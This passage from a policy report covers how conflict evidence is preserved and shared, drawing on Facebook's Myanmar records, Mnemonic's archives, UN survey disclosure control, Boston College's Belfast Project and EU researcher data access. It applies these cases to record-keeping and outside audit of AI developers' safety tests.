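Facebook saved its first copies in August 2018, a month before the Human Rights Council voted to create the IIMM. If it had waited for the investigators to ask, the evidence might have been gone. AI developers should likewise start keeping test records before anyone disputes a result. A developer could keep every run of a safety test, including failed and abandoned runs, for, say, five years after releasing the model. This would take up storage space but would not put users' privacy at risk.

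Legal disputes can discourage companies from keeping records voluntarily. Koenig warned that Faruqui's order might lead platforms to store less, or to encrypt messages so that the platforms never held readable copies. An AI developer worried about lawsuits could set its systems to delete test transcripts after 30 days. A duty to keep them would remove that option, provided it applied to all developers and took effect before testing began.

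Koenig also suggested letting many more organisations have records preserved, because saving a file harms privacy less than opening it, while limiting access mainly to legal investigators. Some human rights groups go further and want independent archives to hold the material. For AI incidents, a journalist or researcher who had found a serious failure could ask the developer to preserve the relevant records, and only an approved auditor could open them. Preservation would need a time limit, since users have good reasons to want their conversations deleted.

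Storing content and metadata separately also helps, because different people may be allowed to see each. The Gambia could get public posts and metadata while the dispute over private messages continued, and the IIMM's strongest evidence of coordination came from administrator lists and IP addresses. For a safety test, the equivalent is a log of the time, model version, test name and computing power used for each run. If the log shows 40 runs of a bioweapons test but the developer's report covers 31, an auditor can ask about the missing nine without reading any dangerous answers. For user incidents, though, metadata may be the most sensitive part, so an auditor should normally see only a code for each account.

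Somebody must also have the authority to see the rest. The IIMM had a mandate to collect evidence and a procedure for handling it. In its *Q&A The Gambia v. Myanmar public hearings* (2026), the IIMM explains that it shares information with both parties, but only if those who provided it agree and sharing would not endanger anyone. This rule protects witnesses, but if it also applies to companies, Meta could stop the IIMM from sharing Facebook's records. An AI developer should not be able to block an auditor's findings in this way, though it could ask the auditor to leave out hazardous details.

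The developer and the audit body should settle these terms before the model's release, including which records the auditor may open, who resolves disputes and how quickly. The Gambia's case against Facebook took more than three years, and an AI developer would probably have replaced the audited model several times by then.

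## Independent archives and data trusts for conflict records

Facebook's copies of the Myanmar pages survived because the company chose to keep them. Other bodies can hold conflict records instead. Mnemonic, a German nonprofit, copies war footage from social media. Two UN bodies publish surveys of people living through crises. Boston College held interviews with former paramilitaries under a promise of secrecy that it could not keep. None of these arrangements is a data trust in the strict sense, because the people in the records lack the rights of a trust's beneficiaries.

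### Copying footage before platforms remove it

Hadi al Khatib founded the Syrian Archive in 2014 to save as much of the online record of Syria's war as possible. Activists were losing phones full of pictures, and Facebook was suspending accounts that held the only other copies. The project grew into Mnemonic, which now runs similar archives for other conflicts.

In 2017 Google announced that YouTube would use machine learning to detect terrorist and violent extremist content. Less than a month later, Syrian groups saw their videos and accounts disappear faster than ever before, Mnemonic's Dia Kayyali writes in a 2022 paper for GIFCT, an industry forum against online terrorism and violent extremism. Footage of atrocities is easily mistaken for propaganda because it is graphic and often shows armed groups on official terrorism lists, but it can also be the only evidence of a crime. The International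 Criminal Court's case against Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan militia commander, rested mainly on videos that showed his role in killing 33 people, according to Al Majalla's *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice*, a reprint of a Foreign Affairs article.

The Syrian Archive starts with a database of sources it considers credible. It copies material from public accounts and channels, accepts files directly from people and organisations, and describes everything in one standard format. For footage from Ukraine, SBS's *Saving history* reports that Mnemonic and the investigative group Bellingcat archived each item with a hash. Archivists then check the metadata and try to establish the filming location, for example by matching a minaret and a row of hills to satellite images.

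Archives detect tampering with hashes, the same technique Twitter used to hide account names. Changing a single pixel in a video produces a completely different hash. Suppose an archivist copies a video on 4 May and records its hash. If a prosecutor computes the hash five years later and gets the same result, nobody has altered the file since 4 May. The match doesn't show whether the video was already altered or faked when the archivist copied it. If the archive keeps the only record of the hash, a dishonest employee could also replace both the file and the hash. The archive can guard against this by giving a copy of the hash to someone outside the archive on the first day.

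Mnemonic holds more than 30 million records, equivalent to over 100 years of video, from Syria, Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Iran, according to its entry in IATI (2026), a register of aid organisations. According to *International Archives Day*, an article about Syria's records, the Syrian Archive has collected, preserved and verified more than 3.5 million items. It seems unlikely that anyone has fully verified that many, since working out where one video was filmed can take hours.

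The archives' websites show only a small part of the material, mostly in databases on particular themes, such as attacks on hospitals. Mnemonic considers other requests individually. Its Ukrainian team planned to make material "selectively" available to national and international investigators, according to the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Mnemonic*. Kayyali calls free and open access "a clear non-starter" because of privacy and security risks. Mnemonic says its work has contributed to French arrest warrants for Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, and three other senior officials.

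Because Mnemonic holds its own copies, it can also measure what platforms delete by checking which items are still online. Users of the Meta Content Library cannot do this over long periods, because Meta deletes their query results every month. But an outside archive can copy only what somebody could see or chose to send in. It has no login records, so it can rarely prove who ran an account. Its contents also depend on which sources the archivists knew about and how quickly they worked. Jamila Ghaddar, an archivist documenting the war in Gaza, told SBS that it could take dozens or even hundreds of organisations to begin capturing "most things". Such an archive is therefore much better evidence that a particular attack happened than of how many attacks there were.

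### Who should hold the evidence?

*Digital Lockers*, a report by researchers at the Human Rights Center of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed ways to preserve such material. According to Thompson's *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence*, the researchers wanted platforms to stop being "accidental and unstable archives" and become stores that investigators and prosecutors could use. An *evidence locker* is a closed store of this kind.

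According to the article in Al Majalla, existing lockers for other crimes, such as terrorism and antiquities trafficking, differ in four ways: who holds the content, who submits it, whether the law compels companies to preserve it, and who can see it. The table compares two real collections and the article's proposed locker for war crimes on these four points.

| | Facebook's Myanmar records | Mnemonic | Proposed locker |
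|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Facebook | A nonprofit | A nonprofit or the company |
| Who selects the material | Facebook, partly at UN investigators' request | Archivists and local groups | Companies, human rights groups and international bodies |
| Legal duty on the company to preserve | None at first | None | Ideally, yes |
| Access | UN investigators; The Gambia for some records | The public for a small part, others on request | Investigators, under clear safeguards |

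Alexa Koenig, who led the Berkeley work, told Thompson in 2022 that human rights groups used to want one big repository open to everyone. Lawyers hated the idea because some of the material could get people killed. She said people now realised that three archives were needed: a public one for history and memory, a secure one for legal evidence, and one for social scientists studying platforms and propaganda. Separate archives suit these groups because a historian may only need to watch a video, while a prosecutor also needs proof of where the file came from and who has handled it since.

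Koenig also said that judges at the International Criminal Court would prefer to get material directly from the company with its metadata intact. But the Blavatnik School of Government's *Mass Atrocities in the Digital Age* argues that companies should not be the custodians of such evidence and do not want to be, and that public pressure gives many of them a reason to delete it. Human Rights Watch points out that investigations sometimes start years after the crime. An intermediary could resolve these problems by taking complete files directly from the company and keeping them for as long as a court might need them.

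Deciding what to preserve is harder. Koenig suggested keeping whatever the platforms' algorithms already remove from a given region during a given period. This would cost little, but it would preserve private people's content along with that of war criminals, and Mnemonic itself opposes indiscriminate preservation because governments could misuse the archive. Kayyali's working group instead asked for a law that would let the International Criminal Court and UN investigators obtain removed content without requiring companies to break American or European privacy law.

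The Conversation published a more radical proposal to spread files across many computers and use a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can edit, so that even the person who uploaded a video could not remove it. Its rationale was that any central archive can be hacked or destroyed, and its example was Israel's 2021 bombing of a Gaza building that housed news agencies. This design would protect evidence well, but it would not protect a witness whose face appears in a video and who later needs it taken down. An archive could instead publish only the files' hashes in the ledger and keep the files themselves closed, with a backup elsewhere, which would provide most of the benefit and still allow deletion.

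### Estimating who could be identified from a survey

Aid agencies collect a different kind of conflict record by asking thousands of households what they eat, whether they have fled and who has been attacked. They want to share the answers so that others can plan aid. These files are called *microdata* because each row describes one person or household. Many appear on the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), a website that the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) runs through its Centre for Humanitarian Data.

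Agencies remove names first, but a combination of ordinary answers can still identify a family. The Centre for Humanitarian Data therefore applies *statistical disclosure control* (SDC), methods that national statistics offices developed for census data. Staff first consider who might want to identify people and what that person would already know. They then pick the *key variables*, which are the answers an outsider could match with other information. An example in the Centre's *Step-by-Step Guide to SDC using sdcMicro* uses the district, household size, and the household head's ethnolinguistic group, marital status, age, gender and disability.

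Free software called sdcMicro then estimates each row's *individual risk*, the probability that someone could correctly identify the person or household it describes. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Run the Disclosure Risk Assessment* explains that this risk depends mainly on how many rows share the same combination of answers and on the sample weights, which show how many people or households in the population each row represents. The *global risk* is the average of the individual risks.

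According to its 2019 guidance note, *Statistical Disclosure Control*, the Centre for Humanitarian Data had recently lowered the global risk it accepts by default from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, though the exact limit depends on the context. Pouye and Sahlu, describing the procedure on HDX, confirm that a file's global risk must be below 3 per cent for it to count as safe to publish.

### How a family of eleven stands out

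Suppose an agency surveys 400 of the 2,000 households in a district, so that each row represents five households. One of them is a family of eleven from a small ethnic minority. Dividing 1 by the estimated number of matching households in the district gives a simple measure of its risk. (The formula in sdcMicro is more elaborate but uses the same information.)

| What the file shows about the family | Matching rows | Estimated matching households | Risk |
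|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Village | 40 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Village and household size | 2 | 10 | 10% |
| Village, household size and ethnicity | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| District, "8 or more people" and ethnicity | 10 | 50 | 2% |

The three answers together make the family's row unique, although no single answer identifies the family. Replacing the village with the district and the exact size with a range, as in the last line, lowers the family's risk of being identified to 2 per cent. However, researchers can then no longer tell whether aid is reaching the minority in that village.

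The average can be low even when the file includes such a family. If 380 of the 400 households have a risk of 1 per cent and the other 20 have a risk of 20 per cent, the global risk is (380 × 1 + 20 × 20) / 400 = 1.95 per cent. The file would pass the 3 per cent test even though 20 households each had a one in five chance of being identified. Pouye and Sahlu say the team therefore also checks that no individual has a particularly high risk.

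Even the figure of 20 per cent assumes that the district has about five such families. A militiaman who grew up in the village may know that there is only one, and if he also knows that the agency interviewed it, he can identify its row with certainty. He could then read what the family said about its income or an assault. The calculation leaves out this kind of local knowledge, so someone who knows the area has to choose the key variables and the limit.

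Putting people into larger groups doesn't fully protect them either. If all ten matching households in the last line said they had sheltered fighters, the militiaman would learn this about the family without knowing which row was theirs.

### Altering and licensing the data

Between the start of 2018 and its 2019 guidance note, the Centre assessed 59 datasets and judged 38 too risky to publish. Contributors agreed to have 14 of these treated, which reduced the risk to 5 per cent or less, but only five of the 14 became public. The other nine, and the 24 whose contributors had not agreed to treatment, ended up private or were taken down.

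Anonymization methods either remove detail, by deleting answers or grouping them (an age of 19 becomes "18–25"), or alter some answers so that nobody can be sure which are true. The World Bank's *Anonymization Report* describes how its team removed detail from one survey. The team deleted names and birth dates, then blanked out individual answers, including 35 for age group, 10 for country of birth and three for household size. It also dropped randomly chosen members of households with more than ten people.

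Some details are too useful to remove. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, normally groups ages, but nutrition experts need a child's age in months to recognise malnutrition. UNHCR therefore kept ages in months in its nutrition surveys and removed the birth and interview dates instead.

Under OCHA's *HDX Terms of Service*, users cannot download anything labelled as microdata until OCHA determines that it can be shared responsibly. OCHA does not change any values without the contributor's permission. If a file is too risky to publish, the contributor can publish a description and share the data on request. The terms make contributors responsible for what they share and exclude any liability for OCHA.

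UNHCR runs its own Microdata Library, which held 884 datasets at the end of 2024 and received more than 1,700 download requests that year, according to Pellandra and Moreno Ramirez (2025), in *The Microdata Library in 2024*. For the more closely controlled files, UNHCR's *Public use data files* sets out a licence:

- Researchers may use the data only for the purpose UNHCR approved, and only to study groups.
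- They may not try to identify anyone, pass the data on or use it for law enforcement.
- UNHCR must see publications before they appear.
- Anyone who breaks the rules can lose access and face legal action.

The licence prohibits misuse but cannot physically prevent it, because researchers get copies of the files. UNHCR's right to see publications first is stricter than Meta's rule for its library, and could discourage criticism of UNHCR's work.

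Until recently, UNHCR did not publish its registration records, which cover whole refugee populations. Disclosure control would have required releasing only a sample and made the data much less useful. UNHCR instead tested *synthetic data*, invented records that reproduce the overall patterns of the real ones, with differential privacy limiting what they reveal about any individual. *Differentially Private Synthetic Microdata* (Kohli) describes these files as the first registration data UNHCR has made available in its microdata library. Researchers can use them to estimate how many families in a camp lack an adult earner, but not to check whether staff recorded a particular family correctly.

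### The Belfast Project's promise of secrecy

In 2001 Boston College's Belfast Project began recording interviews with people who had taken part in the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland that started in the late 1960s. The journalist Ed Moloney directed the project, and Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed 26 republicans. Others interviewed 14 members of Protestant paramilitary groups and one member of law enforcement.

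The college replaced names with codes, and only Moloney and the librarian, Robert O'Neill, had the key to the codes. The college kept the tapes in a room with very limited access. The project's leaders had planned to store a set in Belfast too, but decided that the interviews would be safe only in the United States.

The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *In re* (2012) describes how interviewees were promised more secrecy than the college could guarantee. Before the project started, O'Neill warned Moloney that he could not guarantee the college would be able to refuse a court order. Moloney's contract with the college therefore promised interviewees a guarantee only "to the extent American law allows". But the form that interviewees signed omitted that limit. It restricted access until their death and stated that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me".

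In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with the IRA's Brendan Hughes and the loyalist David Ervine, both of whom had since died. News reports revealed that Dolours Price, a former IRA member, had given interviews and admitted involvement in the disappearance of four people. One was Jean McConville, a mother of ten who was abducted and killed in 1972. The IRA had suspected her of informing.

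British authorities investigating McConville's death asked the United States for help under a treaty between the two countries. In May 2011 an American prosecutor subpoenaed the interviews with Hughes and Price. The college handed over Hughes's interviews, because his death had ended the restriction on them, but fought the demand for Price's. In August a second subpoena demanded everything about McConville's death in the 176 interviews with the other republicans. A federal judge read the material in private and ordered the college to hand over Price's interviews and 85 others.

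### What the appeal court decided

Moloney and McIntyre also challenged the subpoenas, and continued even though the college did not appeal the order on Price. They lost in 2012 for two main reasons. First, the treaty gives private individuals no rights, and courts cannot review the US Attorney General's decision to grant a British request. Second, a promise of confidentiality does not outweigh a criminal investigation. The court relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes*, a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that reporters had to testify before grand juries even if this exposed their sources. It reasoned that researchers could not expect better treatment than reporters, and that the government's interest was even stronger here because the United States also had treaty obligations.

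The college did better in its own appeal over the August subpoena. The government argued that judges had no power to check whether material demanded under the treaty was relevant. The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *In re* (2013) rejected this because enforcing a subpoena is a job for the courts, whatever the executive has promised another country. The appeal judges read the interviews, found that many had nothing to do with McConville's death, and cut the number to be released from 85 to 11.

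A custodian willing to go to court can therefore narrow a subpoena, even if it cannot defeat it completely. The judges' private reading also protected the interviewees better than an all-or-nothing decision would have. But the people with the most to lose had little say in the case. When Moloney and McIntyre asked to join it, the lower court refused, partly because it thought the college represented their interests well enough.

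### The effect on participants and later research

Price died in January 2013, before the second ruling. In 2014 police in Northern Ireland questioned Gerry Adams, then leader of the republican party Sinn Féin, for four days about McConville's murder and released him without charge. He denied any involvement. The tapes also led to charges against Ivor Bell, a veteran republican, but in 2019 a Belfast judge ruled the tapes unreliable and inadmissible, and Bell was cleared. By then Boston College had offered to return interviews to the people who had given them.

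The interviewees thus lost the secrecy they had been promised, and investigators did not get the convictions they wanted. The loss of secrecy also damaged the archive as a historical source. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ruling reopens old 'Troubles' in Northern Ireland* reported that the 2012 decision had thrown the project into disarray. An archive becomes less complete when people withdraw their interviews, and those with the most dangerous stories have the strongest reason to do so.

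The effect on later research is harder to measure, because people who refuse an interview leave no transcript. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the researchers' lawyer warned that the consequences for foreign correspondents could be significant, but he was arguing their case at the time. Columbia University's oral historians apparently already told interviewees that courts could obtain whatever they said. Such a warning probably deters some confessions, but it lets interviewees decide whether to take the risk.

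### Who owes what to whom

All three bodies owe the people in their records less than a trustee would:

| | Mnemonic | UNHCR's library | Belfast Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its duties | Its nonprofit purpose and privacy law | UNHCR's mandate and data protection policy | Agreements with interviewees |
| Can people in the records enforce them? | Partly, through privacy law | Not through the licence | Possibly, but not against a valid court order |
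| Main source of money | Foundations and other donors | Mostly governments | Boston College |

Mnemonic works for victims in a general sense, but many people in its videos have never heard of it. It also depends on outside donors. The Alfred Landecker Foundation has funded its Ukrainian Archive, and the Sigrid Rausing Trust gave it an emergency grant of £75,000 in April 2022. Such grants pay for urgent copying but are a weak basis for keeping evidence for decades. Koenig has suggested a permanent endowment funded by social media companies and large governments. Donors who paid in full at the start could not threaten to withdraw the money later, though they might still try to influence who ran the archive.

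UNHCR's licence includes terms that protect refugees, but refugees cannot enforce them. Nobody outside the agreement can rely on its terms, and the agreement does not waive the UN's legal immunity. That immunity makes it harder for police to obtain the records, but also for a refugee to sue UNHCR over a leak.

Boston College had the most direct relationship with the people in its records, but the form gave it "absolute title" to the tapes and did not make it a trustee. If it had been a trustee, interviewees could have argued that it had a duty to appeal the order on Price. It would still have had to obey a final court order, because a trustee's duty does not override a subpoena. A trust would also have had to decide whether the interviewees' wish for secrecy came before the wish of McConville's children to know who had killed their mother.

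### Outside custody for AI safety records

An AI developer could deposit a copy of its safety test records with an outside custodian as soon as each test ends. The custodian would still have a copy if the developer deleted an embarrassing run. An auditor could compare the deposit with the developer's later report, much as Mnemonic compares its archive with what is still online. The deposit would have to be automatic, because a developer that chose which runs to send could leave out the bad ones.

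The custodian would become an attractive target, though. A thief who broke into one university could steal dangerous test transcripts from five developers, and the university would probably have weaker security than any of them. For the most hazardous material, the developer could deposit only hashes. If it later deleted or changed a transcript, the auditor would find a hash with no matching file but could not recover the original content from it. Short records, such as test scores, also need a random string added before hashing so that nobody can guess them.

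Depositing a second copy with a custodian also creates a second party that can be subpoenaed. The Belfast Project's leaders chose the United States because they thought the tapes would be safe there, but a treaty let British investigators obtain them. Police could also demand chatbot conversations from a custodian, and someone suing a developer could demand its test transcripts. Encrypting the files and leaving the key with the developer would protect them from thieves, but a court could order both parties to cooperate. The best protection for users is to leave names and account details out of the deposit, so that the custodian has none to hand over.

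A law could protect deposited records from subpoenas, as American law already does for some health research. This would remove one of the main risks of placing user conversations in outside custody. But it could also let a developer hide evidence of negligence by depositing its own test records. The protection should cover only the custodian's copy, so that courts could still demand the original from the developer. If the developer had destroyed the original, a judge should be able to open the deposit.

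The custodian needs money that does not depend on the developers' goodwill. A fee for each model, set in advance and payable even if the audit goes badly, would be safer than an annual donation. The agreement should also specify who can enforce it. If only the developer can, the custodian is in effect a storage contractor. An audit body with its own right to sue could stop the developer and custodian from agreeing to delete the records.

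## The EU's legal right of access for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal claim to data from the largest online services, whereas users of the Meta Content Library depend on Meta's permission. Access to non-public data requires approval from a national regulator. A *vetted researcher* is someone the regulator has approved to receive such data for a particular project. Applications opened in October 2025, but a year later there was little public sign that platforms had provided any data.

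### Public and non-public data

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the number of designated services at 28 since August 2026.

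Article 40(12) covers data that people can already see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, apply directly to the company, which must give them access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what they need to study risks in the EU.

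To get non-public data under Article 40(4), researchers must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure and came into force on 29 October 2025. Its examples of data that researchers may request include records of what individual users saw, results of experiments with new features, and archives of content that moderators acted against. These archives could include posts like those that Facebook removed in Myanmar.

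### One request for TikTok data

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe what happened to one of the first applications. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for non-public material such as TikTok's internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported.

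They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission opened its online portal. Platforms must publish a catalogue of their data to help applicants choose what to request. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers can ask for data it doesn't list.

Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or the one where the platform has its EU base. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied to the Dutch coordinator, which could give only a non-binding opinion. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, had to make the decision because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland.

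The deciding coordinator has 80 working days, about four months, and can take longer if it explains why. It considers:

- proof that each researcher belongs to a research organisation, with a declaration of independence from relevant commercial interests and a promise to publish the results free of charge
- details of the project's funding
- a description of the data
- the reasons why the project needs that data, and for what period
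- the risks to confidentiality, security and personal data, and the measures to control them
- a description of the research
- a summary that the coordinator can publish

Coimisiún na Meán refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding fault on five of seven counts. The team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests. It also had not justified the data and periods it asked for, shown that it could keep the data secure, or explained what it would publish without exposing personal data.

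The first failure occurred because the applicants, who worked full time at universities, had sent documents in the wrong language. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that the regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish. The team had prepared its security plans to the standard that had previously won it research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure, in this case under Irish law, and that a university should involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the publication of the regulator's guidance the day after the refusal, too late to help the team.

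### From approval to access

If Coimisiún na Meán had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a *reasoned request*, a formal demand that describes the data and sets the dates when access must begin and end. The coordinator also publishes an overview of the request on the portal.

The platform can ask for changes on two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. If the coordinator rejects the changes, the platform can propose mediation. The table combines the delegated act's deadlines with those in Article 40, which van de Kerkhof (2025) explains in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*.

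| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Propose mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Both | 40 working days |
| Confirm that access has begun | Platform | 3 working days |

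The coordinator can decline mediation, and the platform pays for any that takes place. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands, though either side can go to court at any stage. The Irish law firm Matheson writes in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a platform may need to appeal against the reasoned request straight away if it believes the researcher has no right to any data.

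Van de Kerkhof estimates that the whole process takes up to 150 working days. This excludes the 25 working days for proposing mediation and choosing a mediator. With those included, a fully contested request would take about eight months, even without a court case. He warns that a researcher's funding could run out before the process ends.

The coordinator also decides whether the data goes directly to the researcher or stays in a clean room run by the platform or a third party. Platforms suggest an arrangement for each type of data, but the coordinator does not have to accept it. The operator of a clean room has to show that it provides enough computing power for the project and keeps logs of who used the data. Platforms cannot restrict standard analytical tools or make researchers delete data unless the reasoned request says so. Meta therefore could not impose its library's monthly deletion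 on a vetted researcher without the coordinator's agreement.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Platforms object that outsiders could reveal trade secrets, help attackers or expose users. Under the delegated act, commercial concerns can justify changing the form of access, but they don't automatically justify refusing it. Suppose a platform argues that spammers could exploit a file showing how it ranks posts. The coordinator would consider whether the platform had given evidence of the danger, how likely and serious the harm was, and whether the planned form of access already prevented it. The coordinator could then require the researcher to study the file in a clean room.

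The delegated act deals with the kind of legal uncertainty about privacy that delayed the Facebook URLs dataset. It states that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation, which gives platforms a legal basis for supplying personal data covered by a reasoned request. Researchers still need their own legal basis and must assess the risks to the people in the data. The coordinator may consult a data protection authority. An earlier draft required this, and van de Kerkhof thinks dropping the requirement creates a risk when data leaves the EU.

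A platform's claim that it does not have the data is harder to test. The coordinator can demand an explanation and consult independent experts, but van de Kerkhof points out that neither the coordinator nor the researcher has a full inventory of the platform's data. The meaning of "data" is also open to dispute. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the law never defines the word and that platforms narrow it to aggregated, anonymised datasets. Such datasets would not have helped the UN investigators who linked Myanmar's Facebook pages through their administrators and login records.

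The delegated act does not require a platform to preserve data while a request is pending, so the data will sometimes be gone before the request is resolved. If a militia's posts disappear from a platform's servers in the third month of an eight-month dispute, the researcher can win the dispute and still not receive them.

### Applications and results so far

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most applications asked for social media data, on subjects including illegal content, advertising and AI features.

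That is far fewer than researchers had predicted. Coimisiún na Meán surveyed prospective applicants before the system opened and received 116 responses. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next* reports that 103 respondents planned to apply within the first year and expected to make 602 requests between them. If those requests had come at an even pace, more than 300 would have arrived by mid-May. Survey respondents are probably keener than most, and some may have waited to see how the first applicants fared.

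The Commission said in May that coordinators were assessing the 49 applications, although Ireland had refused at least one by then. The Commission gave no figures for approvals, refusals or data delivered. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, draw readers away from news sites. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request. Firm public evidence that any platform has delivered non-public data through this route is hard to find.

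The delegated act sets no application fee, so applying mainly takes staff time. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 74 per cent of researchers said their organisation could provide legal or contractual help. The rest might have to go through an Irish legal procedure without a lawyer. Delays are also likely because so much of the work falls on the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of the survey, including most of the large social networks.

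### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission's cases on researcher access all concern public data, which platforms have had to share since 2023. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access. A US House committee later published the decision, calling it censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) uses the decision to reconstruct how X had handled applications.

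For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7 per cent. Three employees worked on the applications part-time. X would ask an applicant about one point and then reject the application on another. Anyone who paid X at least $5,000 a month could get equivalent access.

The Commission ordered X to provide access free of charge. It also decided that a platform cannot reject applicants for public data just because they have no institutional affiliation or work outside the EU. A platform's terms also cannot forbid qualified researchers from scraping public pages, though those who scrape must still protect the data. X had until mid-April 2026 to draw up a compliance plan. It is unclear whether access has since improved.

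In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Companies can answer these formal accusations before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. When the Commission summarised its enforcement on researcher access in May 2026, the only outcomes it named were the fine for X and binding commitments from AliExpress, a Chinese shopping platform.

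Meta settled a different part of its case on 30 November 2026, when the Commission accepted its commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Three days later the Commission accused Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Neither step appears to resolve the finding on Meta's researcher access, and the Commission does not seem to have made a final decision on TikTok's researcher access either.

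### Studying a war outside the EU

To qualify for Article 40 access, research has to contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU, or to judging how well platforms reduce them. The Act's list of risks includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. A researcher studying the war in Sudan could argue that a Sudanese militia's videos threaten refugees in Germany, or that a propaganda network active in Sudan also targets European voters. However important its subject, a study that only documented killings in Darfur would be much harder to justify under these criteria.

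In its X decision, the Commission rejected X's argument that a project must be "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU. It accepted that researchers may need to look at other regions to understand a European risk. Marsh and Seiling give the example of collecting posts about elections worldwide to learn how the same actors might interfere in European ones. But the decision concerned public data. For non-public data, a national coordinator interprets the same idea of risk and also assesses whether the project needs all the data it requests. A researcher might get a few months of Sudanese data for comparison but struggle to justify a request for ten years of it.

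The vetted route also suits historians better than prosecutors. Goanta and Iamnitchi question whether it is appropriate for forensic investigations, and expect contracts to stop researchers from sharing the data outside their team. If a vetted researcher found login records linking an army to a hate campaign, a court would probably still have to get the records from the platform.

Universities anywhere in the world can apply. A university in Kyiv or Khartoum, which TikTok's own research programme excludes, could send an application for TikTok data directly to the Irish regulator. Any transfer of personal data out of the EU must comply with EU data protection law. Freelance journalists cannot become vetted researchers unless they join a research organisation, and neither can staff of human rights groups whose main work is not research. Both groups can still apply for public data.

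This openness creates a danger for people who appear in conflict records. Van de Kerkhof warns that governments could misuse data given to universities that are under political pressure, and mentions Russia. He doubts that coordinators have clear enough grounds to reject such applications, because the delegated act mentions risks to the EU's security only as a possible reason for delay. A security service that once had to bribe a Twitter employee might instead get data through a professor at a state university. The coordinator could reduce this risk by keeping the data in a clean room and replacing account names with codes.

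### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of EU users of its search function at 159.1 million. OpenAI's new duties, including those under Article 40, apply from January 2027. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a running summary last updated in October, lists no later designations.

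An AI feature inside a designated service can come under the Act without a separate designation. AlgorithmWatch could therefore ask for data on AI Overviews, which are part of Google's search engine. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* drew a similar distinction between ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot built into X.

Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate the two, and argue that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The designation clearly covers an answer about a ceasefire that ChatGPT gives after searching the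 web, but it may not cover help with writing malware that the model gives without searching.

The public-data route would probably give researchers less from ChatGPT than from a social network, because most conversations are private. Researchers could ask it the same questions thousands of times and record the answers. The X decision suggests that OpenAI could not use its terms of service to forbid this, but nobody seems to have tested whether that argument applies to chatbots.

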